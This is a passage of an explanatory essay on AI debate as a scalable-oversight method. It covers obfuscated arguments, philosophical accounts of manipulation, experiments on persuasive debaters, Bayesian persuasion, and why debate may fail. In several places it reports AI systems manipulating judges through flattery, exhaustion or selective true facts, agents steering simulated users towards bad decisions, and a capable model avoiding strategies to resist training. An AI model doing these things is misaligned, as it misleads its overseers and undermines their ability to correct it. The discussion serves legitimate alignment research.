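The other assumption is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means a robust argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice argues from that majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reduce their share to half, so ρ is 4. If her argument instead has 99 steps and needs all of them, one error in a randomly chosen step ruins it, even though each step has only a 1 in 99 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 99. Small doubts about each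 step of such an argument are enough for a dishonest Bob to defeat an honest Alice.

The theorem in the first version, from June 2025, was wrong because of the way it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects the definition and the proof.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain-language summary of the first version, Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The problem in 2020 was telling long, true arguments from obfuscated false ones, and a protocol that rejects both kinds is safe but does not solve that problem. A proof that needs every step falls outside the guarantee. The summary itself leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving do show that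 a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but someone then has to establish that the evidence is independent. Irving explained in the discussion that Bob must have access to whatever Alice knows, as in self-play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for fuzzier claims.

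*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a newer, simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice declares each subclaim true or false. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins him the debate at once, or pick a subclaim at random and continue with it. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts on her side, so picking one of those at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching an error. If she claims 50 papers out of 99, a single error would reverse the majority, so Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive. He never needs to know which paper she misdescribed. The sensitivity objection also defeats the argument that no range contains a factor of *x*.

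This protocol's guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, but it can require many debates. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of success at each of five levels, he catches a lie about once in 1,000 debates. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers. Making debate work for long, delicate arguments would therefore require a further assumption about how people judge, and no one has yet proposed a convincing one.

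### Arguing for and against one's own beliefs

These proofs describe an ideal debater and show little about what makes a real model's arguments persuasive. In their 2025 study of models' beliefs, Carro and colleagues also tested whether a model persuades better when it argues for what it apparently believes. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every pair debated each of the 145 questions on which all four models had given stable answers, with each model arguing both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

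Carro and colleagues scored the debaters with Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. When both sides wrote their arguments simultaneously, o3 scored highest, with 111 points, and Gemini lowest, with −88. They also rated each model separately for debates in which it argued for and against its recorded belief, and all four models scored higher when arguing for it. The same held when the debaters took turns, and when a single model argued with no opponent.

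Carro and colleagues then compared the arguments outside the debates. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though the models won more debates when defending their beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, for whom lying takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this applies to AI. A simpler possibility is that a model arguing the less popular side has to explain more.

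The first result is weaker support than Carro and colleagues take it to be for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Making each model argue both sides stops any model from benefiting from the easier side, but it doesn't separate the effect of a model's belief from the appeal of the position. For example, one question asks whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. If all the models and the judge think not, every model will do better arguing "no", whether or not sincerity helps. The verdicts in the simultaneous debates fit this explanation, since the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model was defending it. Carro and colleagues themselves conclude that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a good deal.

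The quality ratings don't measure validity either. GPT-5-chat judged relevance, clarity, evidence and how aggressively an argument attacked the other side. It wasn't asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, so a fallacious argument that was clear, relevant and well documented could have won on every criterion.

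## The third goal, manipulating the judge

An argument can be fallacious without being manipulative. The debater may have made an honest mistake that the judge missed despite checking every step. If manipulation is defined as persuasion through a weakness in the judge, Bob's talk of beaches qualifies, but many tactics are harder to classify, and philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

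### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three groups.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Taken literally, this covers little except hypnosis and subliminal advertising, and those only if they worked as well as people imagine. A looser version counts any hidden influence, meaning one that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This covers framing. Patients seem more willing to have an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, though the figures are equivalent. But it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. A still looser version counts every non-rational influence, which even includes dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about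 smoking.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. A liar tricks someone into a false belief. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator may also trick someone into an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or into paying too much attention to something that hardly matters. Claudia Mills describes manipulators as people who knowingly pass off bad reasons as good ones. They treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason that works is as useful to them as a good one. The same is true for a debater rewarded for winning.

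Accounts based on trickery don't explain nagging or emotional blackmail either. A third group of accounts therefore describes manipulation as pressure that is too weak to be coercion. For example, a patient might take a drug only because the doctor would otherwise be upset. Most philosophers who write about such pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation.

Joel Rudinow combined the accounts in 1978 by defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will work, because manipulation is a matter of degree and depends on several features, none of them essential. If Cohen is right, some debates will be borderline cases of manipulation, however carefully anyone reads the transcripts.

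### Manipulation by AI systems

These accounts were mostly written with human manipulators in mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider systems that manipulate people although their designers never intended it. They identify four features that a definition might use, without settling on a combination:

- Incentive: the behaviour increases the system's reward in training.
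- Intent: the system acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

In debate, incentive can't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, because a sound argument can win the judge's vote too.

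Intent is more informative but hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts its behaviour to preserve its influence over a person. This could mean retraining a debater with a judge who is indifferent to flattery and seeing whether the flattery disappears. But if the definition leaves out intent, a debater that tries things at random early in training might count as manipulative because it flattered the judge once by accident.

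Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. This seems to describe any debater that has learned only to win, even when it gives a sound argument, if it chose the argument only because it works. The definition is too broad for judging debates, since in that case the judge has received a good reason and responded to it.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call a known influence persuasion if people accept it and coercion if people don't. A judge always knows that both debaters want to win, so any covertness in a debate has to lie in how a particular statement affects the judge.

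### Four cases from debate

Suppose Alice is right that the passport will arrive too late for Bali. She could say so, or she could describe the judge at the check-in desk with a packed suitcase, watching the plane leave. The description adds emotion but no information. By Noggle's account, it is manipulative if it leads the judge to give the point more weight than it deserves. A missing passport rules out Bali entirely, so no description can exaggerate its importance. Describing a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cancelled flight just as vividly would be manipulative. Emphatic wording is therefore not manipulative in itself. To tell whether it is manipulative in a given debate, someone has to know how much the point matters, and on hard questions the judge doesn't.

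Suppose Bob raises 40 small objections to Alaska. The judge checks ten, gets tired and gives in. Bob hides nothing, so his tactic doesn't meet Carroll and colleagues' covertness condition, but it fits the pressure account well. Michael Cholbi extends the trickery account to similar cases, arguing that people whose resistance has worn down form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. The length of Bob's case is only weak evidence of manipulation, because some true answers need long arguments. A better test is whether a rested judge with plenty of time would have decided differently, which would mean Bob won by exhausting the judge. An obfuscated argument is different because even a rested judge couldn't find the error.

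Flattering a belief that the judge already holds is harder to notice. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. If the judge thinks that a proper holiday means a beach, Bob can present Bali as what any sensible traveller would choose. The judge may then think Bob's argument persuaded them of something they already believed. Irving and colleagues worried that if a false opening statement appealed to such a belief, no reply could change the judge's mind. One of the remedies they suggested was a majority vote of several judges, though that will help little if the judges share the belief.

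But appealing to a judge's beliefs isn't always manipulative. Every argument has to start from something the judge accepts, and the judge's belief may be well founded. The appeal is more suspicious if the debater would have argued the opposite to a judge who believed the opposite. The models in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study did something similar when they switched to the side the judge probably favoured.

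Language models can also flatter people more directly. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), researchers told AI agents to steer simulated users towards bad decisions, and the agents used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. When one simulated user was wondering whether to report unethical behaviour at work, the agent began by complimenting the user's father, and ended by using the user's love of Formula 1 and a dog called Barnaby to make its advice sound reassuring. Agents that planned their approach scored lower on the researchers' measures of manipulation, yet the simulated users complied with them more often. This suggests that looking for obvious signs of manipulation may miss the most effective kind. However, the users weren't real people, and the agents were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding a model for winning would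 teach it these techniques.

In the last case, a trick leads to the right verdict. Suppose Alaska is the better trip because of the passport, but passport rules bore the judge. Alice mentions that the judge's former boss is spending the month in Bali, so the judge chooses Alaska. By Carroll and colleagues' harm criterion, Alice may not have manipulated the judge, since the judge gets a better holiday. But Massimo Renzo counts it as manipulation to make people do something for the wrong reason, even when they have reason to do it.

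Renzo's view is more useful for training. The reward reinforces the remark about the boss, which would have worked just as well if Alaska had been the worse choice. An experimenter who measured only the judge's accuracy would record this debate as a success.

### Misleading with true facts

Alice's remark about the boss may have been true. Carroll and colleagues give another example of misleading someone without saying anything false. Telling someone about real, recent plane crashes may be enough to stop them from boarding a plane. The listener concludes that flying is dangerous, because people don't usually bring up crashes for no reason. Carroll and colleagues regard deception as a special case of manipulation, since manipulation doesn't have to produce a false belief. A patient who hears only the 90% survival rate has a true belief about the operation, but the wording may still change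 their decision.

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits isolates the effect of choosing which facts to show, because the players could do nothing else. The judge was a neural network trained to identify digits from six bright pixels picked at random, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, each player revealed three pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the players' two proposed digits it rated more likely. Before each move, the players simulated 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge.

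For every image, the liar tried each of the nine wrong digits in separate games and won the image if any of these lies succeeded. Even so, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% when the pixels were random and 85.2% after a debate. The judge was also right more often with six pixels chosen by the two players than with six random ones, although one player was trying to mislead it.

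The honest player did much worse when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. In that version, the judge chose among all ten digits and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one, so the liar could change its claim during the game. The honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

On the 11.1% of images where the liar won despite naming a digit, it had mostly claimed an 8 or a 9. The judge's errors on random pixels were more evenly spread. An 8 looks much like a 5 with two more strokes, one at the upper right and one at the lower left, and a 9 looks much like a 4 with the top closed. The honest player couldn't reveal the dark pixels where those strokes were missing.

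The judge failed partly because it was trained on random pixels, so it took no account of who had chosen them or why. A pixel from the lower-left stroke would have been strong evidence for an 8, but the player claiming an 8 never revealed one. To a judge that understood the game, this would have suggested that the stroke wasn't there. The liar exploited the judge's inability to draw this conclusion, manipulating it using only true evidence.

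Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, who argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. Words let her point out what is missing, which the players in the digit game couldn't do. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in informal games, but didn't test this formally.

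### A prosecutor who tells no lies

The digit judge could have done better by thinking about the players' motives. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a judge who knows all about a persuader's motives and reasons perfectly can still reach the verdict the persuader wants far more often than the facts warrant.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

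Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

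| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Judge's decision | Convict | Acquit | |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. The judge then has no reason to prefer either verdict, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts in such cases. (Otherwise, the prosecutor could secure a conviction by making the investigation very slightly more accurate.) The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% of all defendants are guilty.

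No investigation can change what a rational judge believes on average. Here the judge is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and 0% sure in the other 40, which averages 30%, the same as before. But the verdict depends only on whether the judge's confidence reaches 50%, so the prosecutor gains nothing by raising it further, and an acquittal is no worse for the prosecutor when the judge is certain of innocence. The prosecutor therefore designs the investigation to bring as many cases as possible up to 50% and lets the others fall to zero.

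The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, which is no better than acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence. A judge who convicted only when at least 90% sure would do better, because the prosecutor's best investigation would then lead to about 33 convictions, of which about three would be wrong.

This is difficult to call manipulation on any of the three philosophical accounts. The judge knows the prosecutor's aims and methods, reasons correctly, is under no pressure and ends up with accurate beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the prosecutor's purpose as manipulating the judge's action, but the prosecutor exploits no weakness in the judge's thinking. The judge's only disadvantage is relying on evidence that someone else chose to gather.

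Whether the investigation harms anyone depends on what it is compared with. The judge makes as many correct decisions as with no investigation, but 30 fewer than with a fully informative one. The investigation plainly harms the 30 innocent people who go to prison. Measuring harm requires deciding what would otherwise have happened, a difficulty that Carroll and colleagues discuss for AI systems in general.

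So if manipulation requires a weakness in the judge, ruling it out doesn't guarantee that the judge learns the truth. The prosecutor example differs from most debates in two ways. The prosecutor has to choose the investigation before knowing the result, whereas the liar in the digit game sees the whole image before choosing a pixel. The prosecutor also has no opponent, so nobody has a reason to order the test that would clear the innocent.

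### Tactics found in debates between people

The OpenAI researchers behind the physics debates spent the second half of 2019 looking for dishonest tactics, with one person in each debate defending a wrong answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that the early debates, in which people could write what they liked in short messages, didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

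Dishonest debaters often avoided committing to clear answers. In one debate, the honest player asked whether a melting iceberg would still leave the water level unchanged if the ice varied in density. The dishonest player pretended not to understand what varying density meant, then asked an unrelated question to regain control. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also liked to break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that breakdown. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking this breakdown instead of offering another, the judge tended to hear only one complete account.

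The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the only topic of the next round, and the winner of the last round wins the debate. A debater can no longer win by changing the subject, and both have to put forward an argument of their own.

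This structure made other tactics more useful, such as building a misleading argument entirely from true claims, which leaves the honest debater no false claim to take into the next round. Later rules therefore added to each round the question of which answer its claims support. The honest debater can make this question the next topic and explain why the true claims are misleading.

Focusing on one claim at a time also made it easier for debaters to shift the meaning of a word, as in the iceberg debate. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a dishonest debater who says that there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are actually four. If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but 5 has been counted twice. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left and the claim that there are two is false. The debater can leave the word undefined and use whichever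 meaning avoids the current objection.

Cross-examination forces the dishonest debater to choose one meaning, because the honest debater can ask whether "between" includes 5 before deciding what to attack. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater to question later, so the researchers suggested questioning a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. If the teammate's answer differs from the debater's, the judge can see that the meaning has changed.

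Barnes and Christiano later listed more tactics and the rules they had written in response. The list below gives the main tactics and rules from both stages of the work.

| Tactic | Rule written to stop it |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Each round deals with one disputed claim from the round before |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters can argue about which answer the claims support |
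| Changing what a word means | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater must pay part of its score to choose the next topic |
| Overstating confidence | The score depends on the probabilities the debaters gave |

Overstating confidence can help a debater win even when the judge makes no mistake. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so, but the dishonest one says 99.99%. The higher figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so a rule that rewards the better-looking figure favours the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead compare how much probability each debater gave to what turned out to be true. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 relative to the honest one each time the claim is true and loses about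 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater on average gains about 2 in total and loses more than 10.

Repeating a question to prolong the debate doesn't mislead the judge either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar example from Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds. The man manipulated the officer's beliefs but only the psychiatrist's situation. A debater can likewise exploit the rules of the debate without changing the judge's beliefs, and training judges to resist persuasion wouldn't prevent this.

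The evidence that these rules work is limited. The researchers mostly tested them in their own debates and changed them whenever they found a new problem. They didn't measure how much each rule improved the judges' accuracy. Cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but the improved rules didn't stop obfuscated arguments.

Even rules that worked perfectly would protect only the verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can still influence the judge's other beliefs by choosing which true claims to make, how to word them and what order to put them in.

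## Why winning is expected to favour the truth, and where the argument can fail

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example controls what the judge learns because nobody speaks for the defendant, whereas a debate has a speaker for each side. Economists studied the use of opposing speakers long before anyone proposed it for AI. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a decision-maker, such as a buyer or a regulator, who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold facts but can't invent them. If only one of them speaks, a shrewd decision-maker can treat whatever that person leaves out as bad news. If a seller doesn't mention a car's mileage, for example, it is presumably high. But to draw that conclusion, the buyer has to know that mileage matters and that the seller wants a high price.

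Competition can make this shrewdness unnecessary. If some informed party always prefers the right choice when the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, that party will reveal the missing facts, and even a naive decision-maker will choose as well as if they had known everything.

A debate between a correct and an incorrect answer fits this description, because the debater with the correct answer always gains from a correct verdict. However, AI debaters can invent facts, and a judge can't read everything and may misunderstand what they do read. The case for debate therefore rests on five premises:

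1. Lying is harder than refuting a lie.
2. The dispute that remains at the end is simple enough for the judge to settle.
3. The debaters are equally able.
4. Training brings them close to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater would gain by departing alone.
5. The judge's mistakes don't systematically favour one side.

If all five hold, a debater defending a false answer will usually lose to a copy of itself defending the true one, and training will push both towards true answers. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether lying is harder in a particular setting.

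### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

A truthful debater has an advantage because they only have to describe what is there, while a liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might bring up. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey argue that this advantage depends on debaters making broad claims with implications the opponent can check. For example, a debater who says "This brown patch is the dog's ear" is committed to a dog-shaped outline around the patch, and the opponent can look for a place where the image doesn't match it.

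Their mathematical model shows what happens without such claims. In a "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, and debaters reveal the value of one feature per turn. They don't lie about these values, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check one feature per debate. The judge starts with accurate expectations and updates them correctly, but hears only a fixed number of turns from each side. If the answer depends on no more features than one debater can reveal, the truth wins, since either debater can show the judge everything relevant, but if it depends on one more, the result can be as wrong as possible.

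Suppose, for example, that a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its bolts are sound, and that the judge gives each bolt an independent 50% chance of being sound. All 20 are sound, but each debater has only ten turns. The honest debater reveals ten sound bolts, while the dishonest debater spends its turns on the paint, which is irrelevant. The judge now thinks there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the bridge is safe. The dishonest debater is ahead because it had less to prove, even though it has said nothing false and refuted nothing.

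A dishonest debater can also use up the other side's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe a question with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. At first the judge ignores both, because they cancel out. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's confidence collapses, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. Some problems take several turns to answer. If the honest debater has ten turns, three problems that take three turns each will use up nine of them.

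Better rules can remove some of this unfairness. If a debater who calls the bridge unsafe must name a faulty bolt, the judge can inspect that bolt, and a dishonest debater loses. But the same rule hurts an honest debater who has good reason to think some bolt is faulty but can't say which, as happens with obfuscated arguments.

Debate works better in the model when each fact is a separate piece of evidence. The judge's confidence is then easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that an answer is right, because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. A log-odds of −1 means 27% confidence, 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. Each debater's best strategy is to present its strongest evidence, and the verdict goes wrong only to the extent that the evidence left out favours one side.

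That can still be a large error in a short debate. Suppose an answer has four points in its favour, worth 2, 1, 1 and 1, and one point against it, worth 3. Together these give a log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%. The table shows where a judge who starts at 50% ends up if each side makes its strongest points first and the opponent has nothing relevant to add after its single point.

| Turns for each side | Evidence for | Evidence against | Judge's confidence |
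|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 88% |

A short debate favours a side with one striking point over a side with several modest ones. If both sides make their strongest points first, the debate can sometimes stop early without changing the result, because each side's remaining points are worth no more than its last one. For example, if the trailing side's last point was worth 0.5 and it has three turns left, it can gain at most 1.5, so it cannot catch up if it trails by more than that.

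Kovařík and Carey prove another guarantee for questions in which each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. Even if each turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature, after 16 rounds the answer is off by at most a sixteenth of the possible range. They don't say which real questions resemble these favourable cases. Choosing a car may come close to weighing independent points, but a safety argument that fails if any one part fails looks much more like the bridge example.

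### Can the judge settle the last dispute?

Irving and colleagues support this premise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can answer the questions in NP, which include puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. If an opponent can then object, the judge can reward a proposal only if no objection defeats it. This adds another level, as does every further turn.

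If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The judge only has to do a polynomial-time check at the end.

The theorem shows that for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge that makes debate work. That judge can be chosen to suit the problem, whereas developers have to use the people or models available. The proof also assumes that the judge's last check is always correct. For reasons like these, Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

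Some disputes never reach anything the judge can check. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the judge the coin. Other disputes stay unsettled until the judge knows every relevant fact. Suppose the question is whether the bridge has an odd number of faulty bolts. A judge who gives each bolt an even chance of being faulty will stay at 50% until the condition of all 20 is known. A judge who expects nearly every bolt to be sound will do worse, because each time a debater reveals a fault, this judge becomes confident that there are no more. The judge therefore switches between "odd" and "even" with each new fault and sides with whoever spoke last.

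The halving method from the prime-counting debate solves this problem. One debater says whether the number of faults is odd or even in each half of the bridge, the opponent picks the half with the false claim, and at most five halvings narrow the dispute to a single bolt. The feature debate fails on this question because its rules don't let debaters make claims about groups of bolts, not because the question is too hard for the judge.

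Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing for unstable debates by reversing the order of speaking and seeing whether the result changes. Suppose the question asks for a probability, and the judge ends at 30% when one side speaks last and at 70% when the other does. In their model, the debaters do equally well with any answer between 30% and 70%. Whatever the truth is, at least one of those answers is 20 or more percentage points from it.

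The test needs no answer key, so it is useful for the questions debate is meant for. But passing it proves little. In the debate about whether the bridge is safe, the judge ends at the same wrong estimate, 1 in 1,024, whoever speaks last.

### Are the debaters equally able?

Milgrom and Roberts's result needs a party who knows the facts and wants the right decision. If that party is ignorant or inarticulate, competition does much less good. Self-play keeps the two sides equal in general ability, but the same model may be better at arguing for one answer than for the other. Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the debater defending a claim wins by default if the model is good at finding evidence for the claim but bad at finding the evidence against it, even when the evidence against it should decide the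 question.

Training could reduce this difference, since it rewards the copy arguing against the claim for finding better evidence. But it won't help if the model isn't capable of finding that evidence. A stronger model might find it, but could also construct more complicated false arguments, so the balance between the two sides may not improve.

Even a small difference in ability changes which tactics work best. Kovařík and Carey note that a losing player may complicate the game on purpose to make its result less predictable, as people do in Go. Suppose the honest debater wins 80% of orderly debates but only 60% of confusing ones. Its opponent can then raise its chance of winning from 20% to 40% by causing confusion, without finding a good argument.

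Training against an opponent that is too weak is worse. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go-playing model trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength quickly learns bad moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, an amateur player, described having to resist the same habit after many handicap games against weaker players. Self-play avoids this problem for the debaters because their opponent improves as fast as they do. A frozen judge does not improve, however, and remains equally easy to exploit no matter how long training lasts.

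### Does training come near equilibrium?

Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, each looking for details the other had missed. They also hoped that self-play would get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting debaters would be about as capable as AI trained without safety measures, since developers might otherwise not use the method.

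Some properties of debate should make an equilibrium easier to find. In Kovařík and Carey's framework, once the debaters have given their answers, they play a zero-sum game in which both see every move. All the equilibria of such a game give a debater the same expected reward, so a debater can treat each pair of answers as having a known value and choose its answer accordingly. This simplifies the mathematics, but it doesn't show that training a neural network will find the equilibrium. It also doesn't show that the equilibrium is truthful, since perfectly played debates in the bridge example reliably produce the wrong answer.

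These two failures need different remedies, because better training could help if training has stopped too far from a good equilibrium, but it makes the debaters worse if the only equilibrium is a bad one. Irving drew a similar distinction in the 80,000 Hours interview. Some training methods may have a good state that attracts any model that starts close enough to it, while others may have no good state, so training hard enough inevitably ends badly.

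We probably can't learn much from present experiments about which of these is true of debate. According to Irving, current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy drops sharply, while people can keep up an argument for hours. Models that play this poorly aren't near any equilibrium, so their results, good or bad, don't show whether stronger debaters would be truthful.

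The safety case sketch from the UK AI Security Institute makes the missing assumptions explicit. To reward the right behaviour, Buhl and colleagues need four things:

- a debate game;
- guarantees about exploration, meaning assurance that the model has tried enough strategies during training for the reward to have taught it the good ones;
- a solution to obfuscated arguments;
- good human input.

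Exploration matters because training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. If a model never tries an honest strategy that would have won, it is never rewarded for using it. The model can miss the strategy by accident, or a capable model can avoid it on purpose to stop training from changing its behaviour. Once the model has settled into such a habit, its reward stops changing, so it may look as if it has reached an equilibrium.

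Even if all four conditions were met, debate would still be restricted to low-stakes settings, because approximate equilibrium means approximate honesty. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 answers may be acceptable if no single answer can do serious harm, but not if one answer can cause a disaster. The institute based a research programme on the unmet conditions. At least one was still unmet in 2026, when Irving said that nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments, in debate or in other methods of scalable oversight.

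### Do the judge's mistakes favour one side?

Random mistakes by the judge do relatively little damage. Suppose a judge decides 60% of debates correctly and guesses the rest. The true side wins 80% of the time, so a debater still does better by choosing the true answer. Training takes longer because the reward is noisier, but it still favours true answers.

Belief bias is more dangerous because it favours whatever the judge already finds plausible. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from pairs of premises. In one argument, the premises were that no nutritional things are inexpensive and that some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. The argument is valid, but its conclusion sounds wrong. In another,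 the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This conclusion is obviously true but doesn't follow, because the premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument accepted | 89% | 56% |
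| Invalid argument accepted | 71% | 10% |

People accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. Validity affected acceptance of both kinds of conclusion, but much more when the conclusion was unbelievable, perhaps because people check an argument more carefully when they dislike its conclusion. A debater defending a surprising truth would therefore face a stricter judge than an opponent defending a plausible falsehood.

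These people had no opponent. In a debate, an opponent could point out that the second argument is about cigarettes that aren't addictive, and many people would probably see the mistake. How much this helps depends on the judge's bias. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong expectations but reasons correctly. If such a judge starts with 12% confidence in the true answer, a log-odds of −2, the honest debater's evidence must outweigh the other side's by more than 2 in log-odds to win, which the debater may manage in a longer debate. If the judge also gives too much weight to every argument for the familiar side, a longer debate can increase the error.

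A more fundamental doubt is whether human judgement is reliable enough to base rewards on at all. Richard Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, drew on the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's theory that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments rather than to help people learn about the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that this seemed obviously false. He argued that the ability to produce a new type of argument is useless until other people can be persuaded by it. The first person to find that type of argument compelling gains no advantage in debate, and may even do worse by overestimating how well it will work on others. So the ability to recognise good arguments must have had some other benefit. Yudkowsky added that if arguments had served only to move people, there would be no reason for the ones that persuade us to be any use in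 building a spaceship.

Ngo agreed with that last point and offered a clearer version of the theory, in which speakers try to convince listeners and listeners try to tell better arguments from worse ones. The evolutionary question then matters less for debate, because on both accounts listeners benefit from recognising correct arguments.

Yudkowsky's other objection is harder to answer. It concerns an AI trained to produce sentences that a person will rate highly, on a scale from 1 to 100, for how good and useful they seem. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved against human persuaders. Yudkowsky expects that ability to fail against an AI that searches much harder for sentences that score well.

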